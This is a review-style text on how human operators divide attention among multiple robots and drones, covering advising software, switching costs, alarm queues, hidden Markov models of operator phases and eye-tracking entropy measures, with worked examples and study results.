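In a preliminary stage, Rosenfeld and colleagues collected data on how long tasks take. Their software suggested tasks in the order they became available, and 30 students earned a bonus for each suggestion they followed. On average, they filled fewer than eight orders, while computer science students in the later tests filled more than 20. The bonus may have distracted the 30 students from filling orders, and they had less practice than the later groups, so the poor sequence doesn't fully explain the difference.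 Even so, it is hard to argue from these results that operators who follow a system's priorities are allocating their attention well.

Good advice did improve performance. In a comparison between two groups of 15 students, those given the one-action version filled an average of 24 orders, and those without advice filled 22 (p < 0.05). Rated workload did not differ significantly. This is some evidence that priorities make a difference, although the advice covered every task in the warehouse, not only the choice of robot.

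The same qualification applies to a newer experiment with six simulated drones, which Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*. Operators searched a town for missing people in four 20-minute missions, two with advice and two without. The advising software had learned from a small set of recorded human missions and about 1,000 artificial variations on them. It displayed up to three suggestions at a time, such as dealing with a particular alert or changing the drones' search altitude over a type of area.

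With the advice, operators found 20% more targets (p = 0.04) and searched 26.2% more of the area (p = 0.002). Both tests were one-sided, for improvement only. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08 for the targets, so the evidence is much stronger for the increase in area searched than for the increase in targets found. Workload did not differ significantly.

The advice may have helped mainly by reminding operators to do something they tended to neglect. They changed the search settings or the difficulty rating of an area an average of 2.25 times per mission without the advice and 6.75 times with it, and 4.25 of those 6.75 changes came directly from the advice. The experiment therefore shows that advice can help someone supervise several drones, but not that Barr and colleagues found a better way to choose which drone to serve.

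### Guiding the operator or choosing for them

Crandall and colleagues conclude from their experiment that a model should "guide rather than dictate" an operator's attention. They argue that any model of a complicated mission will eventually be wrong, and that operators can make up for its errors only if they are free to ignore it. They also expect the frustration of auto mode to do more harm in long, safety-critical work. They don't argue that operators manage well enough alone. In the first study, only three of the 16 operators deliberately left some of the eight robots unused, although most would probably have scored higher if they had. The researchers recommend looking for good-enough strategies and leaving the final choice to the operator.

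The scroll wheel illustrates their point about models well. If a small change to a mouse can upset the predictions in a laboratory, changes in weather, software or staff could easily do the same in the field. But the experiment's scores for guidance and automatic selection did not differ significantly, so they don't show that guidance works better. The direct evidence for guidance is that people preferred it, while the lower workload in auto mode counts against it.

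The argument also assumes that operators can recognise bad advice. The people in the maze experiment were sceptical, and in guided mode they followed the model only about ten percentage points more often than they matched it when choosing for themselves. The students who accepted over 98% of the warehouse software's suggestions hardly checked them. For operators like these, optional advice offers little more protection from a faulty model than automatic selection does.

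## What does switching between vehicles cost?

An operator who always picks the right vehicle still loses time switching to it and catching up on its situation. Meanwhile, the vehicle the operator just left, or a third one, may run into trouble that nobody sees.

### Reading switches from a log

Suppose the control software records this half-minute with three drones:

| Second | Log entry |
|---|---|
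| 0 | Operator selects drone A |
| 8 | Sends A a new route |
| 12 | Selects drone B |
| 19 | Sends B a new route |
| 21 | Selects drone C |
| 23 | Selects drone A |
| 27 | Changes A's altitude |

The operator switches three times in 27 seconds, a rate of 6.7 switches per minute. The switching time from A to B is 4 seconds, measured from sending A's route to selecting B. The delay before the first useful action on B is 7 seconds. The operator leaves A alone for 15 seconds, from second 8 to second 23. This interval between visits is a different measure from A's neglect time, which is how long A could have operated without attention.

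All these figures depend on assumptions. If the operator kept watching A until second 11 to see it turn, the real switching time was 1 second. The log can't show whether the operator checked C and found nothing wrong or selected it by mistake. The first command to B was useful only if it was the right one. Crandall and colleagues avoid this last problem by estimating the time lost to a switch as the time from the operator's return until the robot's performance begins to rise substantially. They warn that the estimate may not always be accurate. One likely reason is that a slow robot can take several seconds to show the benefit of a good command.

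Researchers also disagree about whether to count switching time as part of interaction time. *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) defines switching time as the time the operator takes to decide which robot to serve next, and treats it as a measure of how efficiently the operator allocates attention. But its calculations include switching time in interaction time, following Olsen and Wood. Anyone who uses a published interaction time therefore has to check whether it includes the time spent choosing a vehicle.

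Switches that involve no click appear only in gaze data, and the analyst needs a rule for what counts as one. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded the eye movements of 12 people watching camera feeds from two robots. Their software counts a shift from one view to another only if the eyes stay on each for at least 100 milliseconds, and it ignores detours of less than 200 milliseconds to other parts of the screen. Different limits would give a different number of switches for the same recording.

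A plain count also gives every switch the same weight, however demanding it is. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026), which concerns people assembling products alongside a robot, gives each kind of switch its own weight, adds up the weights and divides by the observation time. Moving between reading instructions and assembling parts has the highest weight. A similar score for drones could give more weight to a switch from judging a photograph to planning a route than to a switch between two photographs. However, the researchers in the assembly study chose the weights to rank the kinds of switch and did not measure the seconds lost to each one. Dividing by the observation time also makes the score fall between switches, and means that a burst of switching late in a long session would barely change it.

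### Where the time goes

When operators return to a drone, they first have to recall its goal, such as searching the north shore but skipping the harbour. If the display shows the goal, a glance may be enough.

Rebuilding an understanding of the situation usually takes longer. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) lists what an operator in a simulated search-and-rescue mission has to do after spotting a victim in one of several small camera images. The operator selects the robot, finds it on the map by its colour or number, works out which way the robot and its camera are facing, estimates where the victim is, and checks that nobody has already marked the same person. Some operators drive the robot a little way just to see which direction it moves on the map.

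Third, a vehicle may wait for help while the operator is looking elsewhere. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. The robot occasionally got stuck. When people guided it by waypoints without an alarm, they took significantly longer to notice and deal with a stopped robot than when they steered it directly (p < 0.05). With a beep and a flashing icon, the difference disappeared. More autonomy had let people become absorbed in the arithmetic, and the alarm drew their attention back to the robot.

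The switching measures in the drone log start when the operator finishes with a vehicle or selects one, so they leave out the time a vehicle waits unnoticed. To study what operators miss, researchers can make small changes elsewhere on the display and record which ones the operator notices. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser used this method, called change detection, alongside measures of situation awareness and workload in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*.

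### Changing vehicle and changing task

When operators switch from one drone to another, they may continue the same job, such as judging another photograph, or have to do a different one. Psychologists usually estimate how much changing tasks slows people down by comparing how fast they respond when they repeat a task and when they change to another.

Squire and Parasuraman (2010) applied this comparison to people supervising a team of four or eight semi-autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants acted faster when they repeated the same kind of action than when they chose to switch to a different one. Switching took longer with a high level of automation than with a low one. The number of robots did not affect how much time switching added.

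The effect of automation is awkward for designers, because automation is supposed to free the operator to supervise more vehicles. The extra time may be needed because operators who leave more to the robots know less about what each is doing and have more to work out before they act. Participants also chose when to switch, so the extra time may include deciding whether to do so. The comparison is between kinds of action, so it doesn't measure how much time an operator loses by moving to another robot to do the same thing.

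Turning automation on or off can also harm performance. *Adaptive Automation As A Task Switching And Task Congruence Challenge* (2011) reports an experiment in which the system made these changes for the operator. The changes harmed performance when task demand was high and improved it when demand was low. Automation that turns on to relieve an overloaded operator therefore risks harming performance, because it adds a switch when demand is high.

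### Adding switches to the team-size formula

Suppose each switch takes C seconds that the interaction time (IT) does not already include. Serving *n* identical vehicles in rotation then takes *n*(IT + C) seconds. Each vehicle needs a new visit within IT + NT seconds of the start of the last one, where NT is its neglect time. The largest team is therefore (IT + NT)/(IT + C), which equals the usual fan-out, NT/IT + 1, when C is zero. For the vehicle with an interaction time of 10 seconds and a neglect time of 40, the results are:

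| Cost of each switch | Largest team |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 |
| 2.5 s | 4 |
| 5 s | 3.3 |
| 10 s | 2.5 |

A switching time of 2.5 seconds lowers the estimate from five vehicles to four. If the measured 10 seconds of interaction time already include 2.5 seconds of choosing a vehicle, counting that time again gives four when the correct answer is five. The time an operator spends getting re-oriented after selecting a vehicle is normally part of interaction time, so C should usually cover only the gap before the selection.

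Squire and Parasuraman detected no difference in switch cost between teams of four and eight robots, but a single game is weak evidence that the cost is the same. If it is, a designer could measure it with a small team and use the result to plan a larger one.

In a mixed team, each vehicle's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to interact with all the others and make every switch in the round. The order in which the operator serves the vehicles can therefore change how many the operator can handle. Suppose two drones need photographs judged and two need new routes, and a switch takes 1 second between similar jobs and 3 seconds between different ones. Alternating between the two jobs takes 12 seconds of switching per round, while grouping similar jobs takes 8. Grouping is worthwhile only if no drone with an urgent problem has to wait for its group's turn.

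### Choosing among alarms or following a queue

If software can tell which vehicle needs help, it could choose for the operator and put the jobs in an efficient order. This rests on what Lewis and colleagues call the attention scheduling hypothesis, the assumption that software can direct an operator to a particular robot without making the operator less efficient. They tested it in two experiments in which people searched a simulated office building for victims and drove failed robots out of trouble.

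In the first, 30 people with no experience of controlling robots each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms. In another, a panel showed every failed robot and the operator chose among them. In the third, the panel showed failed robots one at a time, in order of failure, and the operator had to deal with each one before the next appeared. All failures were equally hard to repair, so under the hypothesis the two kinds of panel should have worked equally well.

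| Seconds | No alarms | One alarm at a time | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a failure to selecting the robot | 1,210 | 1,120 | 933 |
| From a victim appearing on camera to selecting the robot | 1,559 | 1,548 | 1,303 |
| Neglect | 1,629 | 1,887 | 1,741 |

These must be totals across robots and events, since a session lasted only 900 seconds. Operators who saw all the alarms got to robots with victims in view sooner than those who saw one alarm at a time (p = 0.041) or none (p = 0.025). They also responded to failures faster than operators without alarms (p = 0.021). But the three conditions did not differ in area covered, victims found or rated workload. So the evidence that directed operators did worse than those who could choose is mainly one difference in delay, from a study that made many comparisons.

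After selecting a robot with a victim in view, operators took an average of 17.6 seconds to mark the victim when they saw all the alarms and 14.9 seconds when they had none (p = 0.025). The paper's summary table lists the opposite result, so this measure from the first experiment is of little use.

The second experiment, the 2012 comparison of all alarms with order-of-arrival and shortest-first queues, made it possible for the software to do better than the operator. Thirty people each supervised eight robots, which now failed in four ways. Robots could get stuck, lose their camera picture, respond to commands two or three seconds late, or stop showing their position on the map. A trial with ten other people had shown that the map failure took longest to repair. The shortest-first rule maximises the number of jobs finished, so under the hypothesis it should give the best results.

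| | Order of arrival | Shortest first | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 15.7 | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| Wrong or duplicate victim marks | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.13 |
| Victims seen on camera but not marked | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Total time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 583 s | 478 s | 389 s |

Operators with an open panel showing all the alarms repaired significantly more failures than those following order of arrival (p = 0.003). Operators using the shortest-first queue repaired almost as many as the open-panel group, but directed operators still did worse than predicted. The number of victims found was again almost the same in every condition.

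Lewis and colleagues interpret the unmarked victims as a sign that operators who had to choose among alarms had less attention left for the cameras. These operators may instead have missed more victims because their robots were repaired sooner, got further and brought more victims into view. Every victim who comes into view is either marked or missed, so if operators marked about the same number in each condition, those who missed more had more come into view. The robots travelled slightly further in the all-alarms condition (321 metres) than in the order-of-arrival condition (293 metres), although the difference was not significant (p = 0.186 across the three conditions).

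Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, give a more favourable account of the same experiment and conclude that software can direct attention effectively. They say that operators marked victims faster with the shortest-first queue than with a queue in order of arrival (p = 0.061). The 2014 account gives that p-value for a different comparison, in which the open panel was faster than the shortest-first queue. The experiment suggests that a good queue is better than a poor one, but it gives no reason to prefer a queue to a full list of alarms for repairing robots or finding victims.

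### Why direction helped less than predicted

The prediction was probably too strong. Putting the shortest job first maximises the number of repairs when repairs are the operator's only work. But in these experiments the main task was to find victims, and a robot with a short repair might have been far less useful to the search than one with a long repair.

Lewis and colleagues also suggest that people switch less efficiently when someone else chooses the next task. An operator who chooses can finish a thought, pick a convenient moment and start preparing before the switch. This explanation is consistent with Crandall and colleagues' finding that interactions were longer under automatic selection. Resentment is a less likely cause, because operators reported more frustration with the open panel than with either queue.

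An operator who sees only a single alarm also learns nothing about the rest of the team. The experiments changed both the operator's freedom to choose which robot to repair next and the amount of information on the display, so they can't show which mattered more. A test could separate the two by displaying every alarm but having the software choose the robot.

The remaining explanation is distance. A robot close to the previous one may share walls, doors and other landmarks with it, so the operator has less to work out. A queue that ignores distance might keep sending the operator to unfamiliar parts of the building. Later in 2014, Lewis, Chien and colleagues checked this in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by calculating the average straight-line distance between consecutively selected robots.

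| Average distance (units not stated) | No alarms | Order of arrival | Shortest first | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 21.4 | 22.7 | – | 23.1 |
| Second experiment | – | 45.4 | 43.0 | 42.6 |

Lewis and colleagues write in their abstract that closeness may play a role, but their results don't support this. In the first experiment, operators who chose among alarms moved slightly further between robots than those who followed the queue, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.457). Both groups moved further than operators without alarms, who perhaps tended to notice failures near where they were already looking. The second experiment showed no significant difference at all (p = 0.177). They conclude that the reason for the poorer results under direction "remains unsolved".

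Operators could still take longer to act after switching to a distant robot than to a nearby one. The analysis did not test this. It compared averages between conditions and included every switch, whether the operator was going to repair a robot or mark a victim. Straight-line distance is also a rough guide to how familiar the new robot's surroundings will be, since two robots a metre apart in an office building may be on opposite sides of a wall. Researchers could use the logs to test the effect of distance by matching the distance of each switch with the delay before the next useful action.

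### Inferring phases of attention

A list of switches doesn't show what the operator was trying to do. Selecting a robot and driving it forward could be part of a repair or a search for victims. Researchers can use a hidden Markov model to estimate such phases from the order of the actions.

The model assumes that the operator is always in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own probabilities of producing each action and of leading to each state at the next step. If z<sub>t</sub> is the state and x<sub>t</sub> the action at step t, the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is

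P(z<sub>1</sub>) P(x<sub>1</sub> | z<sub>1</sub>) × the product, over all later steps, of P(z<sub>t</sub> | z<sub>t−1</sub>) P(x<sub>t</sub> | z<sub>t</sub>).

The software adjusts these probabilities to make the recorded actions as likely as it can, then infers which states probably produced those actions. The researcher normally has to choose the number of states, and names them afterwards.

The model's estimate of what the operator is doing depends on earlier actions as well as the current one. Suppose the operator is either searching or repairing, and stays in the same state from one action to the next 80% of the time. Driving commands make up 90% of actions during repairs and 30% during searches. If the estimated chance of repairing was 90% after the previous action, a driving command leaves it at 90%, but if it was only 10%, the same command raises it to 51%.

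In *Attention Allocation for Human Multi-Robot Control* (2018), Chien, Lin and colleagues used this method to compare an open panel with a shortest-first queue when the robots' reports of their own failures were not always reliable. With the shortest-first queue, performance in finding targets and resolving failures was stable across all levels of reliability. The researchers considered results such as the number of targets marked a poor guide to operators' intentions. Their hidden Markov models showed fundamental differences between the two displays and between levels of reliability.

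Those differences are good evidence that the operators' pattern of actions changed, but weaker evidence that their thinking did. An open panel lets the operator choose among several failed robots, while a queue offers only one. That alone would make the action sequences differ, so fitting a model to them would probably produce different states even if both groups had the same intentions.

Before treating the states as phases of attention, researchers should check that the model predicts new operators' next actions better than a simpler model with no hidden states, and that refitting it to different people gives similar states. Passing both tests would show only that the states summarise behaviour well. Researchers could go further by telling operators when to search and when to repair, then checking whether the model recovers these changes from the log alone.

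Another check is to ask operators. Zhou and colleagues showed people replays of their own gaze shifts and asked why they had moved from one view to the other. Most could give plausible reasons, but several doubted that these had been their thoughts at the time. One couldn't tell whether the replay had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Agreement between such reports and a model's states would be encouraging, but neither could be treated as ground truth for the other.

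### What a high switch rate means

A switch rate on its own says almost nothing about how well an operator is doing. Three hypothetical operators each switch 60 times in ten minutes:

| Operator | Requests for help | Visits without a command | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 4 s |
| B | 20 | 40 | 25 s |
| C | 56 | 4 | 12 s |

Operator C switches often because the mission produces many events, and makes about one switch per request. Operators A and B make three switches per request. Operator A seems to be checking on the whole team of drones and catching problems early. Operator B may be undecided. The order of visits would help confirm this, because an undecided operator keeps returning to the same two or three drones within seconds, without giving a command, while another drone waits. A low switching rate can also be a sign of trouble, since an operator who has forgotten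 every drone but one hardly switches at all.

The analyst should therefore divide the number of switches by the number of requests and read the result together with the waiting times. An operator can respond promptly and still spend a lot of time switching. If each switch takes 2.5 seconds, operator A spends 150 of the 600 seconds moving between drones, and reliable alarms might make many of those visits unnecessary.

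## What do eye movements show about attention to several vehicles?

A command log misses the times when an operator checks a vehicle without sending it a command. Gaze recording can capture these checks, but only indirectly. An eye tracker produces a stream of screen positions, which the analyst has to turn into fixations, assign to areas of interest and summarise in a few numbers. The analyst's choices at each step affect the result.

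### From gaze samples to fixations

Moacdieh, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Workload and Workload Transitions on Attention Allocation*, used an eye tracker that recorded 60 positions per second. They defined a fixation as a cluster of at least six positions, all within 75 pixels of each other, so the shortest possible fixation lasted about 100 milliseconds. They treated everything else as saccades, the fast jumps the eyes make between fixations.

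Other researchers define a fixation differently. *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers* (2018) uses a minimum duration of 80 milliseconds and a maximum spread of 100 pixels. In *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015) counted the eyes as fixating while they moved at less than 30 degrees per second.

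If an operator glances at a drone's battery level for five samples, or about 83 milliseconds, the glance counts as a fixation under the 80-millisecond rule but not under the six-sample rule. Quick looks at two drone icons 90 pixels apart could count as two fixations with the 75-pixel limit but as one with the 100-pixel limit.

Eye trackers also lose data, and not always at random. Moacdieh and colleagues dropped five of their 21 participants because too many samples were missing. Peters and colleagues got complete records from only two of their four participants. The other two had squinted and leaned towards the screen because the text was too small. People who struggle with a display may therefore be the most likely to be missing from the analysis.

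### Where one area ends and the next begins

Moacdieh and colleagues' eye tracker had an average error of 0.78 degrees, about a centimetre or nearly 40 pixels on their screen. An error this size hardly matters for a large video panel, but it can shift a recorded fixation from one drone's icon to the next.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested pilots from the drone delivery company Wing and counted their fixations in each of 16 cells on a map of crewed air traffic. In one task, two simulated aircraft appeared close to the edges of a cell. For one group of three pilots, that cell received 7% fewer fixations than in the quiet period before, while a neighbouring cell received more than four times as many. An analyst who looked only at the cell containing the aircraft would have concluded that the pilots had ignored them. The pilots could also zoom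 the map, so the same cell did not always cover the same airspace.

Areas of interest that move with the vehicles avoid some of these problems. In the driving simulator in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), software extended a line from the driver's eyes into the virtual scene and recorded the first object it hit, so the areas for cars and trucks moved with them. Some lines ended at invisible walls used to control traffic, and the researchers had to classify those samples as unknown targets. Drone control software has the map position of each icon, so it could use a similar method, but it would still be uncertain which icon the operator was looking at where icons overlap.

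Some displays change too much for even this to be practical. The prototype control room in *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* (2025) had hundreds of changing elements. The researchers measured how widely gaze was scattered over the whole screen, which avoids the need to draw boundaries but doesn't show what people were looking at.

### Spread, directness and duration

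Moacdieh and colleagues sort gaze measures into three groups. Spread describes where people look, directness describes how efficiently their eyes move around the display, and duration describes how long they look.

| Group | Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Spatial density | Share of the cells in a screen grid that contain any gaze |
| Spread | Stationary gaze entropy | How evenly gaze is spread over the areas of interest |
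| Directness | Transition rate | Moves between grid cells per second |
| Directness | Scanpath length | Total distance the eyes jump, usually per second |
| Directness | Gaze transition entropy | How unpredictable the next area is, given the current one |
| Duration | Mean fixation duration | Average length of a fixation |

Spatial density is the share of grid cells that an operator's gaze lands in, so an operator who looks at 120 of 400 cells has a density of 0.3, however many times they look at each one. Researchers usually read a long scanpath as a sign of inefficient searching, but its length also depends on the layout. Even an efficient operator will have a long scanpath if the two drones that need help are in opposite corners of the screen.

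### Calculating the two entropies

Both entropies come from information theory and are usually measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If π<sub>i</sub> is the share of fixations in area i, and p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that the next fixation after one in area i is in area j, then:

- Stationary gaze entropy: H<sub>s</sub> = −Σ<sub>i</sub> π<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> π<sub>i</sub>
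- Gaze transition entropy: H<sub>t</sub> = −Σ<sub>i</sub> π<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>ij</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>ij</sub>

*The effects of task difficulty on gaze behaviour during landing* (2023) describes the calculation. The analyst counts the fixations in each area to get each area's share, then counts the gaze moves from each area to every other area and divides each row of the resulting matrix by that row's total.

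Suppose a display has a map and a video window for each of two drones. The operator returns to the map after every look at a video, and then turns to either video equally often, in no fixed order. Eighty moves might give this matrix, with probabilities in brackets:

| From | To map | To video A | To video B | Share of fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0 | 20 (0.5) | 20 (0.5) | 0.50 |
| Video A | 20 (1.0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
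| Video B | 20 (1.0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The stationary entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The maximum for three areas is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits, so gaze is spread almost evenly. The transition entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5 bits, because the only uncertainty is which video the operator will look at after the map.

The maximum stationary entropy grows with the number of areas, so raw values from different displays aren't comparable. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) divides stationary entropy by its maximum to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator in the example scores 0.95 on this scale.

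Repeated fixations on the same area can raise transition entropy even when the operator visits the areas in the same order. If the same operator makes exactly two fixations on every visit, half of all moves stay within an area, and the entropy rises from 0.5 to 1.25 bits. Removing the repeated fixations would bring it back to 0.5 bits. A fixation rule that merges or splits nearby fixations can also change the entropy when the visiting order stays the same. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* (Fu, Peña and colleagues, 2026) analysed pilots' instrument scans both with and without repeated fixations.

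Researchers also use the name "gaze transition entropy" for a different quantity. *Metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive strategies of gifted and average children* (2021) treats all moves between areas as one distribution, rather than using a separate distribution for the moves from each area. The four kinds of move in the example are equally common, so this version gives 2 bits. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

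Stationary entropy also has variants, because an area's share can be a share of fixations or of viewing time. Lee and Jung (2026) calculated both in *Structural Coupling Between Shannon Entropy and Dwell-Time Entropy* and found a correlation of 0.84 when people judged car designs and 0.89 when people identified accidents on nuclear power plant displays. Some of this agreement is automatic, since more fixations usually add up to more viewing time. The two versions can still differ if one drone gets many brief glances and another gets a few long stares.

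Transition entropy also needs a lot of data. With 16 drones as separate areas, there are 240 possible moves from one drone to another. The Wing pilots made about 85 fixations per minute, so a one-minute record could contain at most about a third of those moves, and an entropy calculated from it would tend to be too low. *Beyond the first glance* (2026) applies the Chao-Shen correction for small samples. In *Real-Time 2nd-Order Gaze Metrics*, Duchowski et al. (2024) found that their live version of transition entropy was sensitive to how much recent history it used, which matters for any system meant to warn of trouble within a minute.

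### Reading the two entropies together

Four hypothetical operators, each with four drones, show how the entropies combine when the analyst counts every fixation:

| Gaze pattern | Stationary entropy | Transition entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at A, B, C and D in a fixed rotation | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Looks at any of the four drones at random | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Alternates between A and B | 1 bit | 0 bits |
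| Looks at A or B at random | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first operator covers everything in a predictable order, while the last dwells unpredictably on two drones and ignores the others. Transition entropy can't exceed stationary entropy when both come from the same long record, so the last operator's gaze is as unpredictable as it can be with only two drones. An analyst who looked at transition entropy alone would rate the last operator's gaze as more orderly than the second operator's.

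Maeng and Itoh (2025), in *Effects of Threat Visibility and Geographic Knowledge on Attention Allocation*, interpret high stationary entropy with low transition entropy as systematic exploration. They interpret high values of both as scattered attention without a consistent strategy, and possibly a high mental load. These are reasonable first guesses, but an operator who promptly checks each drone that raises an alarm will also have unpredictable gaze if the alarms arrive in an unpredictable order. An operator who checks the drones in a fixed order will look systematic even if drone C is heading for closed airspace while they check A and B.

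Entropy also doesn't depend on which area gets the attention. An operator who spends 80% of the time looking at drone A and 20% at drone B has a stationary entropy of 0.72 bits, the same as an operator who spends 20% on A and 80% on B. If only drone A is in trouble, the first operator may be doing well and the second badly.

This may help explain a result from Maeng and Itoh's own experiment, in which 40 people each supervised a single drone through four emergencies. Maeng and Itoh divided the screen into two areas, the drone's camera view and the control display with its map. Neither entropy differed significantly between the emergencies, but the probabilities of people's gaze moving between the two areas did (p = 0.004). For example, people looked from the camera to the map less often when a flock of birds was in the way than when a single bird approached. Maeng and Itoh suggest that having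 only two areas made the entropies less sensitive.

More work can either raise or lower gaze entropy. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, reanalysed an experiment in which students used a joystick to keep a moving target inside a square, watched gauges and responded to radio messages. When the joystick task became harder, average transition entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19 and stationary entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.58. But students who received 16 messages in 20 minutes had higher entropies than those who received four. The harder joystick task kept their eyes in one place, but they had a reason to look elsewhere when messages arrived.

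Cui and colleagues think the students with more messages adopted a broader scanning strategy, because 12 extra messages of 30 seconds each were unlikely to affect the average for a whole session. But those messages took up six minutes, or 30% of the session, so the students' responses to them could explain much of the increase.

No single level of gaze entropy is good in every situation. Lee and Jung found that people with better situation awareness in simulated nuclear emergencies had lower gaze entropy, presumably because they concentrated on the important indicators. Ding, Murzello and colleagues found the opposite in drivers taking over from an automated car, where those with better situation awareness spread their gaze over more areas (*Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, 2024). During a single mission, an operator with several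 drones may need to scan widely until something goes wrong and then concentrate on the problem.

### Sixteen drone feeds under changing load

Moacdieh and colleagues tested how these measures respond when the workload changes. Each of their 21 students monitored up to 16 simulated drones in four 15-minute sessions, and 16 of the students remained in the analysis. The main task was to spot targets in the active video feeds. The students also re-routed drones away from no-fly zones, stopped fuel leaks and answered chat messages. One of these secondary tasks came up every 20 seconds in every session.

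Only the number of active feeds varied. It stayed at 3 to 5 in the low-load session and at 13 to 16 in the high-load session. In the other two sessions it repeatedly rose from the low level to the high one, either by one feed every ten seconds or all at once.

| | Low | High | Gradual rises | Sudden rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 83.5% | 58.2% | 69.7% | 72.1% |
| Response time for targets found | 2.37 s | 3.42 s | 2.86 s | 2.86 s |
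| Secondary tasks done correctly | 88.4% | 89.9% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Response time for secondary tasks | 5.09 s | 5.03 s | 3.88 s | 3.70 s |

Moacdieh and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of sudden and gradual rises in load, although they had expected sudden rises to do more harm. The students may have come to expect the sudden rises, because there were five in one session. They did the secondary tasks best when the load kept changing, and about equally poorly when it stayed low or high.

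Six of the nine gaze measures responded to the load:

| Measure | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Both entropies | Highest at low load; also higher at high load than with gradual rises |
| Average saccade length and scanpath length | Highest at low load |
| Spatial density | Higher at low load than with gradual or sudden rises |
| Transition rate | Lower at low load than with gradual or sudden rises |
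| Mean fixation duration, area enclosing all fixations, rate of sharp reversals | None |

The lack of an effect on fixation duration is notable because researchers often use that measure to study workload. Moacdieh and colleagues had predicted longer fixations as performance got worse. They suggest that the students may have had no trouble making out the information on the display. An average could also hide a change if some fixations became longer and others shorter.

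The researchers explain the other results by suggesting that students with little to do looked around the whole display without much of a system. This may have helped them find targets, but it made them slower and less accurate at the secondary tasks. Under heavier load, the students followed a more planned sequence.

The display layout could explain part of this pattern more simply. All 16 video feeds were in one panel, which counted as a single area of interest in the entropy calculations. More active feeds gave students more reason to keep their eyes in that panel, which would lower both entropies and shorten the jumps. But the transition rate used a grid of small cells, so it did count moves from one feed to another. It could therefore rise even as the entropies fell. The layout wouldn't explain why the entropies were higher under constant high load than when load rose gradually, so the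 students' strategy may have changed as well.

### Attention to panels is not attention to vehicles

Suppose an operator with a similar display spends 80% of the time on the video panel, 10% on a map and 10% on messages. An analyst could treat the panel as one area or each of its 16 feeds as a separate area:

| How the operator looks at the feeds | Entropy with one video area | Entropy with 16 video areas |
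|---|---|---|
| Equal time on each of the 16 | 0.92 bits (58% of maximum) | 4.12 bits (99% of maximum) |
| All the time on one | 0.92 bits (58% of maximum) | 0.92 bits (22% of maximum) |

With one video area, the entropy correctly measures how an operator divides attention among the panels, but it doesn't measure how they divide it among the drones. An operator who watches every drone therefore gets the same score as one who has forgotten 15 of them.

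Most of the studies in this field share the limitation of measuring gaze by task or display panel instead of by vehicle. Cui and colleagues used three tasks as their areas of interest, and Peters and colleagues used six panels of a simulator with four or eight vehicles. When the participant with four vehicles was not searching an image, 51% of his gaze fell on the map, which showed all the vehicles. The researchers wanted to improve the interface, and panels are the right unit for deciding which window to enlarge, but not for finding out whether the operator was watching a particular vehicle.

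An analyst could measure attention to each vehicle by labeling every display element with the vehicle it describes. A look at drone 3's video, fuel warning or map icon would then count as attention to drone 3. General looks at the map would need their own category. This labeling takes more work than drawing boxes around panels, and it would still miss covert attention, which shifts without an eye movement.

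### When more drones do not bring more fixations

In highly automated fleets, operators may pay little attention to individual vehicles. Adams and colleagues, in a collaboration between Oregon State University and Wing, tested six Wing pilots in a simulator of the company's delivery service. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions, with an average of about 29 drones in the air in the first and 76 in the second. The pilots' main decision was whether to pause the whole service because of nearby crewed aircraft or bad weather.

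| | About 29 drones | About 76 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations per pilot | 5,348 | 4,979 |
| On the map of crewed air traffic | 44% | 54% |
| On the drone delivery display | 23% | 19% |
| On the weather and chat displays | 3% | 4% |
| Elsewhere | 30% | 23% |

Operators made 7% fewer fixations when they had more than twice as many drones. But the total is a poor measure of demand. People are nearly always fixating on something, so the number of fixations in an hour can rise substantially only if each one gets shorter. The average fixation lasted about 0.62 seconds in the first session and 0.65 seconds in the second.

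The pilots spent most of their time watching for other aircraft, and the share of fixations on the display of their own drones fell as the fleet grew. Viewing time on that display fell from about 24 seconds per hour for each drone in the air to less than 8. The pilots were watching the airspace and the weather, which affected all the drones together, rather than dividing their attention among 76 drones.

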